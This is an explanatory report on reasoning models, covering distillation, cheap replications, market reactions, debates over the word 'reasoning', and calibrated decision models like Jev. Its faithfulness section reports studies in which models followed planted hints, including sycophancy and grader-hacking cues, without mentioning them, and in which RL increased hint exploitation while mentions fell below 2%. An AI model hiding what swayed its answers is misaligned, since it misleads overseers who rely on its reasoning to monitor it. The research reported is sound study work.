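This teaches the student much more per example than reinforcement learning does. A 5,000-token solution provides 5,000 targets, one for each token, while in reinforcement learning the whole attempt gets one reward. The student also doesn't need to find a correct solution itself first.

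DeepSeek compared the two approaches on models with 32 billion parameters. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a Qwen base model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. A Qwen model trained on R1's text scored 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. Training on R1's text therefore worked better at that size than repeating the reinforcement learning, and it took less computation, but it was possible only because R1 already existed.

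The distilled models also show that a name can spread to models built with a different technique. Ollama, a popular program for running models on home computers, listed them as "deepseek-r1", so many people who said they had R1 on a laptop had a Qwen or Llama model fine-tuned on text R1 generated. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME.

Distillation gave companies a reason to hide their models' reasoning. xAI described the mind of Grok 3 (Think) as "completely open" to users, but *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that the company obscured some of the reasoning tokens to make distillation harder.

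#### The display alone

Within days of o1's release, a developer published g1, a program that prompted an ordinary Llama model to reason in titled steps and displayed them one after another, much as ChatGPT displayed o1's. The model had no new training. g1 combined chain-of-thought prompting, a technique from 2022, with a new interface, and its developer described it as a prompting experiment. A less honest seller could have marketed the same program as a reasoning model, and a buyer watching the steps would have found it hard to tell the difference.

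### Replications for the price of a dinner

Early in 2025 several groups reported rebuilding parts of the technique for very little money.

| Project | Recipe | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 (University of California, Berkeley) | Fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 examples, mostly written by QwQ | About $450 |
| TinyZero (also Berkeley) | R1-Zero's training on a 3-billion-parameter model, for number puzzles | Under $30 |
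| s1 (Stanford and others) | Fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 examples written by Gemini Flash Thinking | About $6 |
| Open-R1 (Hugging Face, which hosts open models) | Rebuild R1's missing data and training code in public | No single figure |

The *s1* paper looked for the simplest way to get behaviour like o1's. According to *One Weird Trick for Better Reasoning*, the researchers threw out questions that ordinary Qwen models could already solve, had Gemini write a chain of thought for each of the rest, and kept 1,000 that covered the subjects evenly and had the longest chains. They then trained the model for 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

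They also controlled how long the model reasoned, a technique they called budget forcing. Their software either cut the reasoning off early or replaced the token that ended it with "Wait" so that the model continued. Accuracy rose with the number of reasoning tokens. The model solved 50% of the 2024 AIME without being forced to continue, which put it about level with o1-preview but behind o1.

Willison's *S1* repeats the $6 figure for s1, which covers only chip rental for the last stage of training. Running 16 chips for 26 minutes uses about 7 chip-hours, so $6 implies less than $1 each. At the roughly $3 per chip-hour that Sky-T1 paid, s1 would have cost about $21. Neither figure includes Alibaba's pre-training of Qwen, Google's training of Gemini, failed experiments or salaries. The low price applies to someone who already has a good base model and access to a reasoning model's text.

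TinyZero is the best test of the training method because it had no teacher model. In its puzzles, the model has to combine a few given numbers into a target number, and a program checks the result. The model learned to try combinations and check them. DeepSeek, however, had found that models with 7 and 16 billion parameters barely improved on the AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The results probably differ because an untrained small model sometimes solves a number puzzle by luck, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward, but almost never solves an AIME problem.

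*DeepSeek-R1* cites both TinyZero and Open-R1 as work it inspired. Open-R1 began with distillation, the easier part of reproducing R1. In February 2025 it released 220,000 mathematics problems with solutions generated by R1, which let anyone distil R1 without running it.

### "Deep research"

A second label, "deep research", spread even faster. In December 2024 Google launched Deep Research, a feature of its Gemini chatbot that planned a search, read many web pages and wrote a report with references. On 2 February 2025 OpenAI launched a product with the same name. For this product, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train a version of o3, the successor to o1, on browsing tasks.

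Hugging Face published an open version of OpenAI's product about a day later. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing and reading files, it scored 55%, against 67% for the original. It still relied on OpenAI's o1 model for reasoning and copied only the software around the model. That software had a large effect on the score, which fell to 33% when the developers had the model write its actions in a standard data format instead of program code.

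Perplexity, an AI search company, launched its own Deep Research on 14 February, and xAI announced "DeepSearch" five days later as its first agent. By then the name referred to the output, a long report with sources, more than to how the product worked. Google's first version didn't use a reasoning model. The label therefore helped customers know what they would receive, but a benchmark result for one "deep research" product didn't show how well another would perform.

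### The sell-off of 27 January 2025

On 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company on the American stock market up to then. DeepSeek's chatbot had just become the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips if a Chinese company could match o1 cheaply.

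Most of the technical information was already public. DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, and a December paper had reported the figure that alarmed people, about $5.6 million of computing for the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on. Over that weekend, more investors began paying attention, and each could see others selling.

The figure was also easy to misread. It was an estimate of what the chips would have cost to rent at $2 an hour, and it left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek later estimated the extra cost of R1 in the same way:

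| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

That adds about 5% to the cost of V3. It excludes DeepSeek's earlier trial runs on a smaller model and the cost of buying the 512 chips it used.

Nvidia's shares rose 9% the next day. They fell again in the spring, when new American tariffs hit the whole market, but by June they were above their price before the January sell-off. In July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. Customers clearly had not stopped buying chips, though the recovery doesn't prove that the January sellers were foolish, because share prices reflect much besides DeepSeek.

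### The case for more chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had made the opposite argument three weeks before the crash. He described three "scaling laws", under which models improve with more pre-training, more training afterwards (including reinforcement learning), and more computing for each answer. In March he said AI now needed easily 100 times as much computing as people had expected a year earlier.

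He sells the chips, but DeepSeek's own measurements support part of his argument. On mathematics competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 output tokens. Although the technique was cheap to train, it was expensive to use because R1 wrote 12 times as much text per problem, or about five times as much per problem solved.

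Better models can reduce the computing needed per answer again. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 outperformed o3 while writing 50% to 80% fewer output tokens. If an answer needs a fifth of the tokens, customers have to ask five times as many questions to keep the same number of chips busy. Huang's forecast therefore also rests on a guess about demand, because the scaling laws describe how accuracy responds to computing but don't predict how much accuracy people will pay for.

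Investors and companies made that guess with very large sums, though many of the headline figures were plans.

| Money | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion over four years | Stargate, data centres for OpenAI, January 2025 | Announced plan |
| About $20 billion | Nvidia's licence for the chip technology of Groq, a specialist in running models, December 2025 | Price from press reports |
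| More than $10 billion | OpenAI's use of Cerebras chips to run models, January 2026 | Contract running to 2028 |
| More than $1 billion in a year | Anthropic's purchases of reinforcement-learning environments, September 2025 | Internal discussion, from press reports |
| $91 billion | Alphabet's capital spending in 2025 | Spent |
| $72 billion | Meta's capital spending in 2025 | Spent |

At the start of 2025, Alphabet expected to spend $75 billion that year and Meta $60 to $65 billion. Both spent more, so the DeepSeek shock didn't lead either to cut back. But these totals cover all their data centres and equipment, including those for advertising and cloud customers, and neither company reports how much it spent because of reasoning models.

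### Environments and new laboratories

Once R1's method was public, the algorithm was no longer scarce. DeepSeek concluded that the training needs hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough computing power. It could build automatic checks for mathematics and programming contests, but it said that reliable checks were hard to build for writing, and that it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each test took so long.

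That created a market for reinforcement-learning environments. An environment is software in which a model attempts a task and a program scores the result, such as a copy of an online shop where the model has to find and buy a particular item. Start-ups such as Mechanize, founded in 2025, build them for AI companies. The $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed would be about 3,400 times DeepSeek's estimate for training R1, but the comparison is loose because the first figure is a budget for many models and the second is an estimate of rental costs for a single project.

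Investors also backed laboratories built around the same idea. Periodic Labs, founded in 2025 by Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, formerly of Google DeepMind, raised $300 million that September. It plans to use the results of real physics and chemistry experiments as the reward. David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, and in February 2026 press reports put its planned first round at about $1 billion. The companies will spend these sums over years. As with the world-model companies, the founders' reputations may explain much of the investment.

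OpenAI was already raising money before it had the label. Fortune noted that o1 arrived as the company sought billions of dollars, and in October 2024 OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion round. Reports of a valuation of about $150 billion had appeared the day before o1's release, so the launch may have helped close the deal but can't have started it.

### Why a method that is easy to copy can still be a large advance

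It took four months for an open-weight model to match o1 in mathematics, and a few weeks later researchers came close to o1-preview on a budget of a few dollars. The imitators skipped the expensive work of finding out what worked, so their speed and small budgets don't show that there was little to copy.

DeepSeek's list of failures shows some of the work that later groups skipped. Besides the small models that didn't improve, DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to explore possible moves. It abandoned the approach because text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and the model meant to guide the search was too hard to train. A group that read the R1 paper in January 2025 could go straight to the method that worked, and o1 had already shown that some method did.

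How quickly a technique spreads is therefore poor evidence of how large or small an advance it is. But Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also built reasoning into their main models, even though it made answers slower and more expensive, and kept it there after the separate label had lost its novelty.

Fast copying matters to anyone who invested in o1 expecting a lasting monopoly. OpenAI's lead over open-weight rivals in mathematics lasted about 130 days, until DeepSeek released an equivalent model for free.

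## Is "reasoning" an accurate word for what these models do?

OpenAI's rivals copied its method and its word "reasoning", although Google preferred "thinking". Both words normally describe something people do, so these labels suggest that the models do it too. AI researchers were arguing about such names long before language models. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott made fun of colleagues who named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce.

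McDermott used the term "wishful mnemonics" for names that programmers give to pieces of code and that assume what the code is supposed to show. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND may mislead a lot of people, starting with the researcher. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives another of his examples, a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program records only that happiness is a G1073. According to a summary by the programmer Ireson-Paine, McDermott admitted to making these mistakes himself.

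The test works on reasoning models too. Imagine that OpenAI had launched o1 as a "G0034 model", which writes a long stretch of "G0035 text" before it answers. Its exam scores would be just as high. But few people would read G0035 text as an explanation of the answer, or assume that a G0034 model that solves a small puzzle can solve a larger one of the same kind. "Reasoning" therefore makes three claims that need separate evidence:

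- **Steps:** the output contains intermediate steps.
- **Causes:** those steps are what produces the answer.
- **Generalisation:** the method carries over to new and larger problems, as valid inference should. Someone who really knows how to add three-digit numbers can also add thirty-digit ones, given time and paper.

### Are there steps?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 can read the steps, often pages of them, that it writes before its answer. It is less clear whether those steps form a valid argument, because training rewarded only the final answer.

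OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't show customers their models' raw chains of thought. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said anyone could read its chain of thought. But Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that the company had released a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another OpenAI model.

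### Do the steps cause the answer?

The text clearly has some effect, since Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the gain from training by changing a few of a base model's tokens. But much of it may be unnecessary. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on models' answers to mathematics questions. It also describes a 2024 study in which rows of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. Wei and colleagues had earlier found that dots did not help, but they only prompted a finished model, while the 2024 researchers trained theirs to use the dots.

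A separate question is whether the text mentions what actually swayed the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test with the same six kinds of hint:

1. The model answers a question with no hint, and picks B, say.
2. It gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, C.
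3. If it now picks C, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. A second model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

A model fails this test when a hint leads it to answer C, but its chain of thought argues for C on scientific grounds and never mentions the hint. Yanda Chen's team found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. In another experiment, reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

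Young's results, from 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, were higher. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 influenced answers, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended heavily on the kind of hint:

| Hint | What the model saw | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that it had chosen this option before | 35.5% |
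| Sycophancy | A claim that a Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags that appear to contain the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | The answer that the automatic grader supposedly expects | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | An answer supposedly taken from the key without permission | 79.4% |
| Visual pattern | The hinted option always listed first | too few cases |

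R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge accepted a looser kind of acknowledgement. A second judging method applied to the same answers gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%, so no single percentage measures how honest a model's chain of thought is. In both studies, chains of thought often left out something that changed the answer.

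It is also not clear that reasoning training caused the omissions. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than ordinary models do. An incomplete chain of thought can still help cause the answer. The professor's opinion may lead the model to write an argument for C, and that argument may then lead it to answer C. But the hint experiments undermine the idea that a reader can learn from the chain of thought why the model answered as it did.

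#### The case against "thoughts"

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept that a model's intermediate tokens improve its accuracy, but in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* they object to treating those tokens as an account of how the model reached its answer.

Their best evidence comes from models trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the record of a standard search algorithm (A*) solving it, and the resulting path. Because the algorithm has exact rules, a program could check every step the model wrote. The validity of the steps was only weakly correlated with the correctness of the path. The researchers then paired each maze with the search record of a different maze. Models trained entirely on these swapped records did about as well as models trained on the right ones, and accuracy fell only when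 the training data mixed the two. Further training with GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, made the paths more accurate, but not necessarily the steps.

The length of the text could also mislead. When the researchers removed the walls, which made a path trivial to find, the model often wrote extremely long records and sometimes reached the length limit.

The experiment shows that text can help a model without being a valid argument. It doesn't show that this usually happens in a large general model, which has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Kambhampati and colleagues also point out that accuracy fell when DeepSeek fine-tuned its model on readable solutions. That is true of the first fine-tuning stage, but the finished R1 did slightly better than R1-Zero on the AIME, so readable text didn't reduce the final model's accuracy on that exam.

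The practical danger they describe is easier to accept. In their study of people who couldn't check the answers themselves, participants who saw the intermediate text or a summary of it trusted the model more, whether or not it was right, and accepted more wrong answers than those who saw only the answer.

One reply, from Baker and colleagues as summarised by Young, is that an incomplete chain of thought can still help people monitor a model if it correlates with the behaviour they are worried about. This argument supports reading the text for warning signs, but not relying on it as a justification.

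### Does the method generalise?

The best-known argument that "reasoning" is an inaccurate word for what these models do came from Apple researchers in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules, and used a simulator to check every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
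|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of N disks between pegs, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^N-1$ moves | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers along a line | $(N+1)^2-1$ moves | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their agents, leaving no actor with a rival's agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | About 3 pairs |
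| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of N blocks | Depends on the arrangement | 30 blocks for R1 |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, the ordinary model it was built from, giving each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better with fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models were clearly ahead, and on the hardest, both scored about zero. So the training let the models solve harder puzzles before they failed.

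More surprisingly, the models wrote less as puzzles approached the collapse point, although they had plenty of tokens left, and they did no better when the prompt included the solution algorithm. The second result seems like strong evidence against generalisation, because following a known procedure is about the simplest inference there is.

#### Impossible puzzles and output limits

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied to Apple's paper within days and credited an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing. Its most damaging objection was that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Apple had tested those sizes and counted every attempt as a failure.

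Lawsen also argued that Apple had mistaken long outputs for hard problems. At roughly 10 tokens per move, a solution for 13 disks takes 81,910 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models could write. Some models stopped early and wrote that they were keeping the answer short. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that solves 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise, so the result shows that the models could write the algorithm but not that they could carry it out.

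The limit can't explain the collapse at eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. A small, steady error rate might explain it, because it can look like a sudden collapse as solutions get longer. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, it writes $T$ tokens without a mistake with probability $p^T$. At 99.9% per token, it would finish five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never.

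Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping the unsolvable crossings and the towers above 12 disks. To test whether random sampling caused the slips, they also had R1 always pick its most probable token. Its accuracy collapsed slightly earlier, though the token a model rates most probable can still be wrong. Slips don't explain the River Crossing failures either, since 11 moves need only about 110 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few larger versions of that puzzle because they are rare on the web. If so, the models' learned approach depended on familiar cases more than a general method would.

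A later retest had mixed results. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that models still failed at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, even when they could work in stages, but that they solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable puzzles. The River Crossing result is less impressive than it sounds, because large puzzles are solvable only if the boat holds at least four people, and then the same steps always work. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the steps repeat until everyone is across.

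Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, call the failure an "agentic gap", meaning that the models had no way to act, for example by running code. Shojaee and colleagues answer that a student who uses software in an integration exam hasn't shown that they can integrate. Allowing software makes sense for a customer who needs the puzzle solved, but not for a researcher who wants to know whether the model itself can follow a procedure.

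All of these experiments used models from 2025. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a training quirk and that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem, but he gave no figures from a retest. Other researchers still find models taking shortcuts. A study by Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could solve analogy-like visual puzzles using surface features instead of the general rule the puzzles were meant to test.

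### What the proofs of 2026 settle

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the release included no paper, only a four-page note and the source code of a proof written in Lean, a proof assistant in which a computer checks every step.

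The code was about 17 million lines long. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

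In September OpenAI had also announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that the company had fully formalised its results in Lean.

These proofs settle the claim about steps more strongly than any chain of thought could, because each step in a finished proof follows from what came before. They also show that 255 moves was not a general limit on how much valid inference a system built around a language model can produce.

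Formally verified proofs show almost nothing about how a model found them. Lean checks only the finished proof, not the text the model wrote while looking for it. A system could reach a valid proof through a sensible line of thought, or by generating a huge number of fragments and keeping those that pass. Even the mathematical explanation came after people knew the proof was correct. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still reduced the central inequality to thirteen statements that it did not prove.

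The proofs only partly settle whether these models generalise. Simple recall can't explain the Riemann result, because no proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed for a model to remember. Kambhampati has a looser working hypothesis. He told Quanta Magazine that models perform "approximate retrieval", stitching together familiar patterns of steps, and that this works best where a program can verify the result. But mathematicians also build new proofs from known techniques. The Riemann result can't count for or against his hypothesis unless the hypothesis predicts something that a system that works this way cannot prove.

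It is also unclear how much credit the model alone deserves. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Lean could also reject mistakes. The unit distance result is a better test of a model by itself, because OpenAI's model solved the problem in one attempt and, according to Bubeck, without Lean.

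Neither result measures reliability. A theorem needs only one correct proof, and failed attempts use only computing time. Valid inference, however, should work every time its premises hold. Apple's puzzles tested for that consistency, and a doctor or judge would need it from a model when no program can check the model's conclusion. Measuring it in the models of late 2026 would require puzzles known to be solvable, answers that fit within the output limit, and a count of every failure.

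## How does a decision model work?

A decision model reads the text, the question and the list of possible answers once and generates no tokens, whereas a reasoning model generates thousands before it answers.

The first decision model sold under such a label was Jev, which the San Francisco company TypeSafe opened to early users on 15 September 2026. TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida, had worked at OpenAI on the research behind ChatGPT. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026), he called Jev a "System One model", a name borrowed from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking (Jevals, *What is Jev?*, 2026). Willison, in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (2026), thought "decision model" was a better name.

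### One ticket, three questions

A request to Jev consists of a "state", which is the text or data to judge, and questions that specify what to judge about it. An unofficial Japanese guide, *Jev 図解ガイド*, reproduces an example from TypeSafe's instructions. The state is a support ticket from a customer who has spent three days trying to connect an account with the payment company Stripe. The connection keeps failing, and the customer is losing sales and wants help quickly.

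| Question | Type | Possible answers | What Jev returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle this? | Choice | Technical, billing, sales | 0.840, 0.159, 0.001 |
| How frustrated is the customer? | Score | 0 calm, 1 frustrated but polite, 2 furious | 1.035 |
| Does the message convey urgency? | Noul | Yes or no | 0.999 for yes |

The developer writes the questions and the possible answers in ordinary language and can change them with every request. A Choice can have up to 255 options, and a Score can have 2 to 10 levels. "Noul" is short for Bernoulli, the name of the probability distribution for yes/no outcomes.

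A Score is the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities. If 96.5% of the probability is on level 1 and 3.5% is on level 2, the average is 1.035. Splitting the probability evenly between "calm" and "furious" could also give an average near 1, so a careful developer would also look at the separate probabilities.

Jev also returned a "confidence" of 0.596 for the first question. This is separate from the probability that "technical" is right, and probably measures how concentrated the three probabilities are. Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Dividing the entropy of these probabilities by the maximum possible for three options, then subtracting the result from one, gives 0.594, and rounding could explain the difference. A rule such as "act if above 0.8" would therefore route this ticket automatically if applied to the probability, but hold it back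 if applied to the confidence.

Ordinary program code handles the remaining steps. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes another of TypeSafe's examples, in which Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, while the code checks whether the customer is eligible and applies the refund limit.

### Reading the answer from one pass

TypeSafe has not published how Jev turns a ticket into these numbers. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, showed a simple way to get the same kind of output from an ordinary open-weight language model:

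1. Software writes the ticket, the question and the options as a multiple-choice problem, with A for technical, B for billing and C for sales. It tells the model to choose one letter.
2. The model reads this text once, with its reasoning mode switched off.
3. At the last position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, just as it does when it is about to write the next word.
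4. The software keeps the scores for A, B and C and throws away the rest.
5. Softmax turns those three scores into probabilities.

The last step is the same softmax that a chatbot uses to choose its next token, applied to three tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. Suppose A scores 4, B scores 2 and C scores 1. The probability of "technical" is then

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^2 + e^1} = \frac{54.6}{64.7} \approx 84\%$$

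and billing and sales get 11% and 4%. (The scores are invented, and it is a coincidence that Jev also gave "technical" 84%.)

Each letter is a single token, so one pass is enough. With numbers, the model would need an extra pass for each digit and another to mark where the number ends. The letters limit the method to 16 options, A to P. A yes/no question becomes a choice between two options, and a Score becomes a choice between ordered levels.

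None of this requires further training. An unmodified Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters scored 79.6 on a test set that Geuter and colleagues built, and Jev scored 80.1, so a product like Jev could plausibly work by using the letter readout.

They also fine-tuned their models. The trained readout adds a correction to the model's own scores for the letters. This correction starts at zero, so training begins from the version above. At the same time, they trained small matrices added inside the network, a technique called LoRA that leaves the original weights unchanged. In their ablations, the added matrices produced most of the improvement, and training the readout alone produced little or none.

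### What does 84% mean?

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If it gives "technical" a probability of 84% on 100 different tickets, about 84 of them should belong to the technical team. Calibration makes the probabilities useful to a program. A company that can tolerate one misrouted ticket in ten could automate every answer above 90% and send the others to a person, but only if the model is calibrated.

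The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts the answers into bins by the probability of the top option, and compares the average stated probability in each bin with the share of answers that were right. Take 1,000 tickets:

| Average stated probability | Tickets | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 93% | 2 points |
| 80% | 300 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 45% | 15 points |

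The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of tickets in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 15 = 5.7 \text{ points}$$

Real tests use more bins, such as the 15 in *OmniDecisionBench* (2026). A model can have a low ECE without being useful. If half of all tickets are technical, a model that answers "technical, 50%" every time has an ECE of zero but can't tell which tickets are technical.

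#### Temperature scaling

Language models often give probabilities that are too high. Geuter and colleagues found this with Gemma and corrected it with temperature scaling, a method Chuan Guo and colleagues described in 2017. The method divides every score by the same number, the temperature $T$, before applying softmax.

With a temperature of 2, the scores 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities change from 84%, 11% and 4% to 63%, 23% and 14%. "Technical" still comes first and accuracy stays the same, because dividing every score by the same positive number can't change their order. But a program that acts only above 80% would now pass the ticket to a person.

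A developer chooses the temperature by comparing values on examples with known answers, using the same penalty as in pre-training. This penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Suppose that 100 tickets all get scores of 4 for technical, 2 for billing and 1 for sales, and that 63 are technical, 23 billing and 14 sales. The average penalty is 1.05 without scaling and 0.90 with a temperature of 2, so the developer chooses 2.

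Geuter and colleagues fitted one temperature for each type of question and never let it fall below 1, so scaling could make the model less confident but not more. For yes/no answers, their published software then moves any probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer, so an answer of 55% comes out as 80%. This is probably because JevBench, a public leaderboard for these models, has a special rule for yes/no answers in the middle. A company that uses the software to route tickets would probably want to remove that step.

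#### Is Jev calibrated?

Almeida's announcement promises calibrated probabilities with every answer. *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) objects that calibration depends on the user's data as well as on the model. Two companies can define spam the same way but receive very different mail. Jev returns the same probability to both for the same message, and that probability may be right for only one of them.

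The tests so far suggest that he is right about the problem but that his title is too strong. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), from the University of Bonn, tested the model on 37 datasets with 346,009 requests, for less than $10. It found that the probabilities for Choice questions were well calibrated, but the yes/no probabilities needed a different cut-off for each task. On a dataset of unfair clauses in terms of service, tuning the cut-off raised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 0.50 to 0.75.

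*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) found that Jev was poorly calibrated even on a Choice question. Its answers were right 97.5% of the time when it gave them a probability of 1.0, but only 44% of the time when it gave them between 0.6 and 0.7. Each message had 77 possible labels, many more than the Stripe ticket has. Fitting a single temperature on 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third, a good result for about an hour of labelling.

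#### Rewards that lead to honest probabilities

TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD). Ordinary reinforcement learning would harm calibration. Suppose 84 of every 100 tickets like the Stripe one belong to the technical team, 11 to billing and 5 to sales. If training rewards only correct answers, answering "technical" brings the most reward, so its probability rises towards 100%.

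*Bongard* (2026), which describes a rival open design, works out a reward that avoids this. Training draws one answer at random, using the model's current probabilities. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability that the model gave that answer. For "technical" the average reward works out like this:

| Model's probability for "technical" | Average reward | Effect of training |
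|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.84 − 0.70 = +0.14 | Probability rises |
| 84% | 0.84 − 0.84 = 0 | No change |
| 95% | 0.84 − 0.95 = −0.11 | Probability falls |

Training therefore settles at the true frequency. Training with GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1, would not, because GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group. *Bongard* shows that this also pushes the favourite answer towards certainty.

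The same derivation makes the "reinforcement learning" in RLCD look optional. When the training data include the correct answer, an ordinary loss pushes the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning does on average, with less random noise. Sampling an answer from the model helps only when the feedback is limited to whether that answer was right. Geuter and colleagues used no reinforcement learning. TypeSafe may have a good reason for using it, but has not published enough for anyone to check.

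### Why it is cheap

An ordinary chatbot could answer the three questions about the Stripe ticket in a sentence or two, but it would have to write them one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. When it reads the ticket, all the tokens are there from the start, so the chips can process them together. A decision model stops after the reading, and ordinary code adds the formatting.

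The second saving comes from processing shared text only once. This saves little on the Stripe message, which is only about 30 tokens long. But suppose the help-desk software sends the customer's whole 2,000-token history with 50 questions of 40 tokens each. Fifty separate requests would process 50 × (2,000 + 40) = 102,000 tokens. If the model processes the history once and reuses the stored intermediate results for every question, the total is 2,000 + 50 × 40 = 4,000 tokens. At Jev's price of $0.042 per million input tokens, the cost falls from 0.43 cents to 0.017 cents.

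The saving depends on the number of questions and the lengths of the history and questions. A request with one question saves nothing. At these lengths, the saving cannot exceed a factor of 51, however many questions the developer adds, because the model must still process 40 tokens for each one. Computation falls by slightly less than the token count does, because the model must use the stored results for the whole history when it processes each question.

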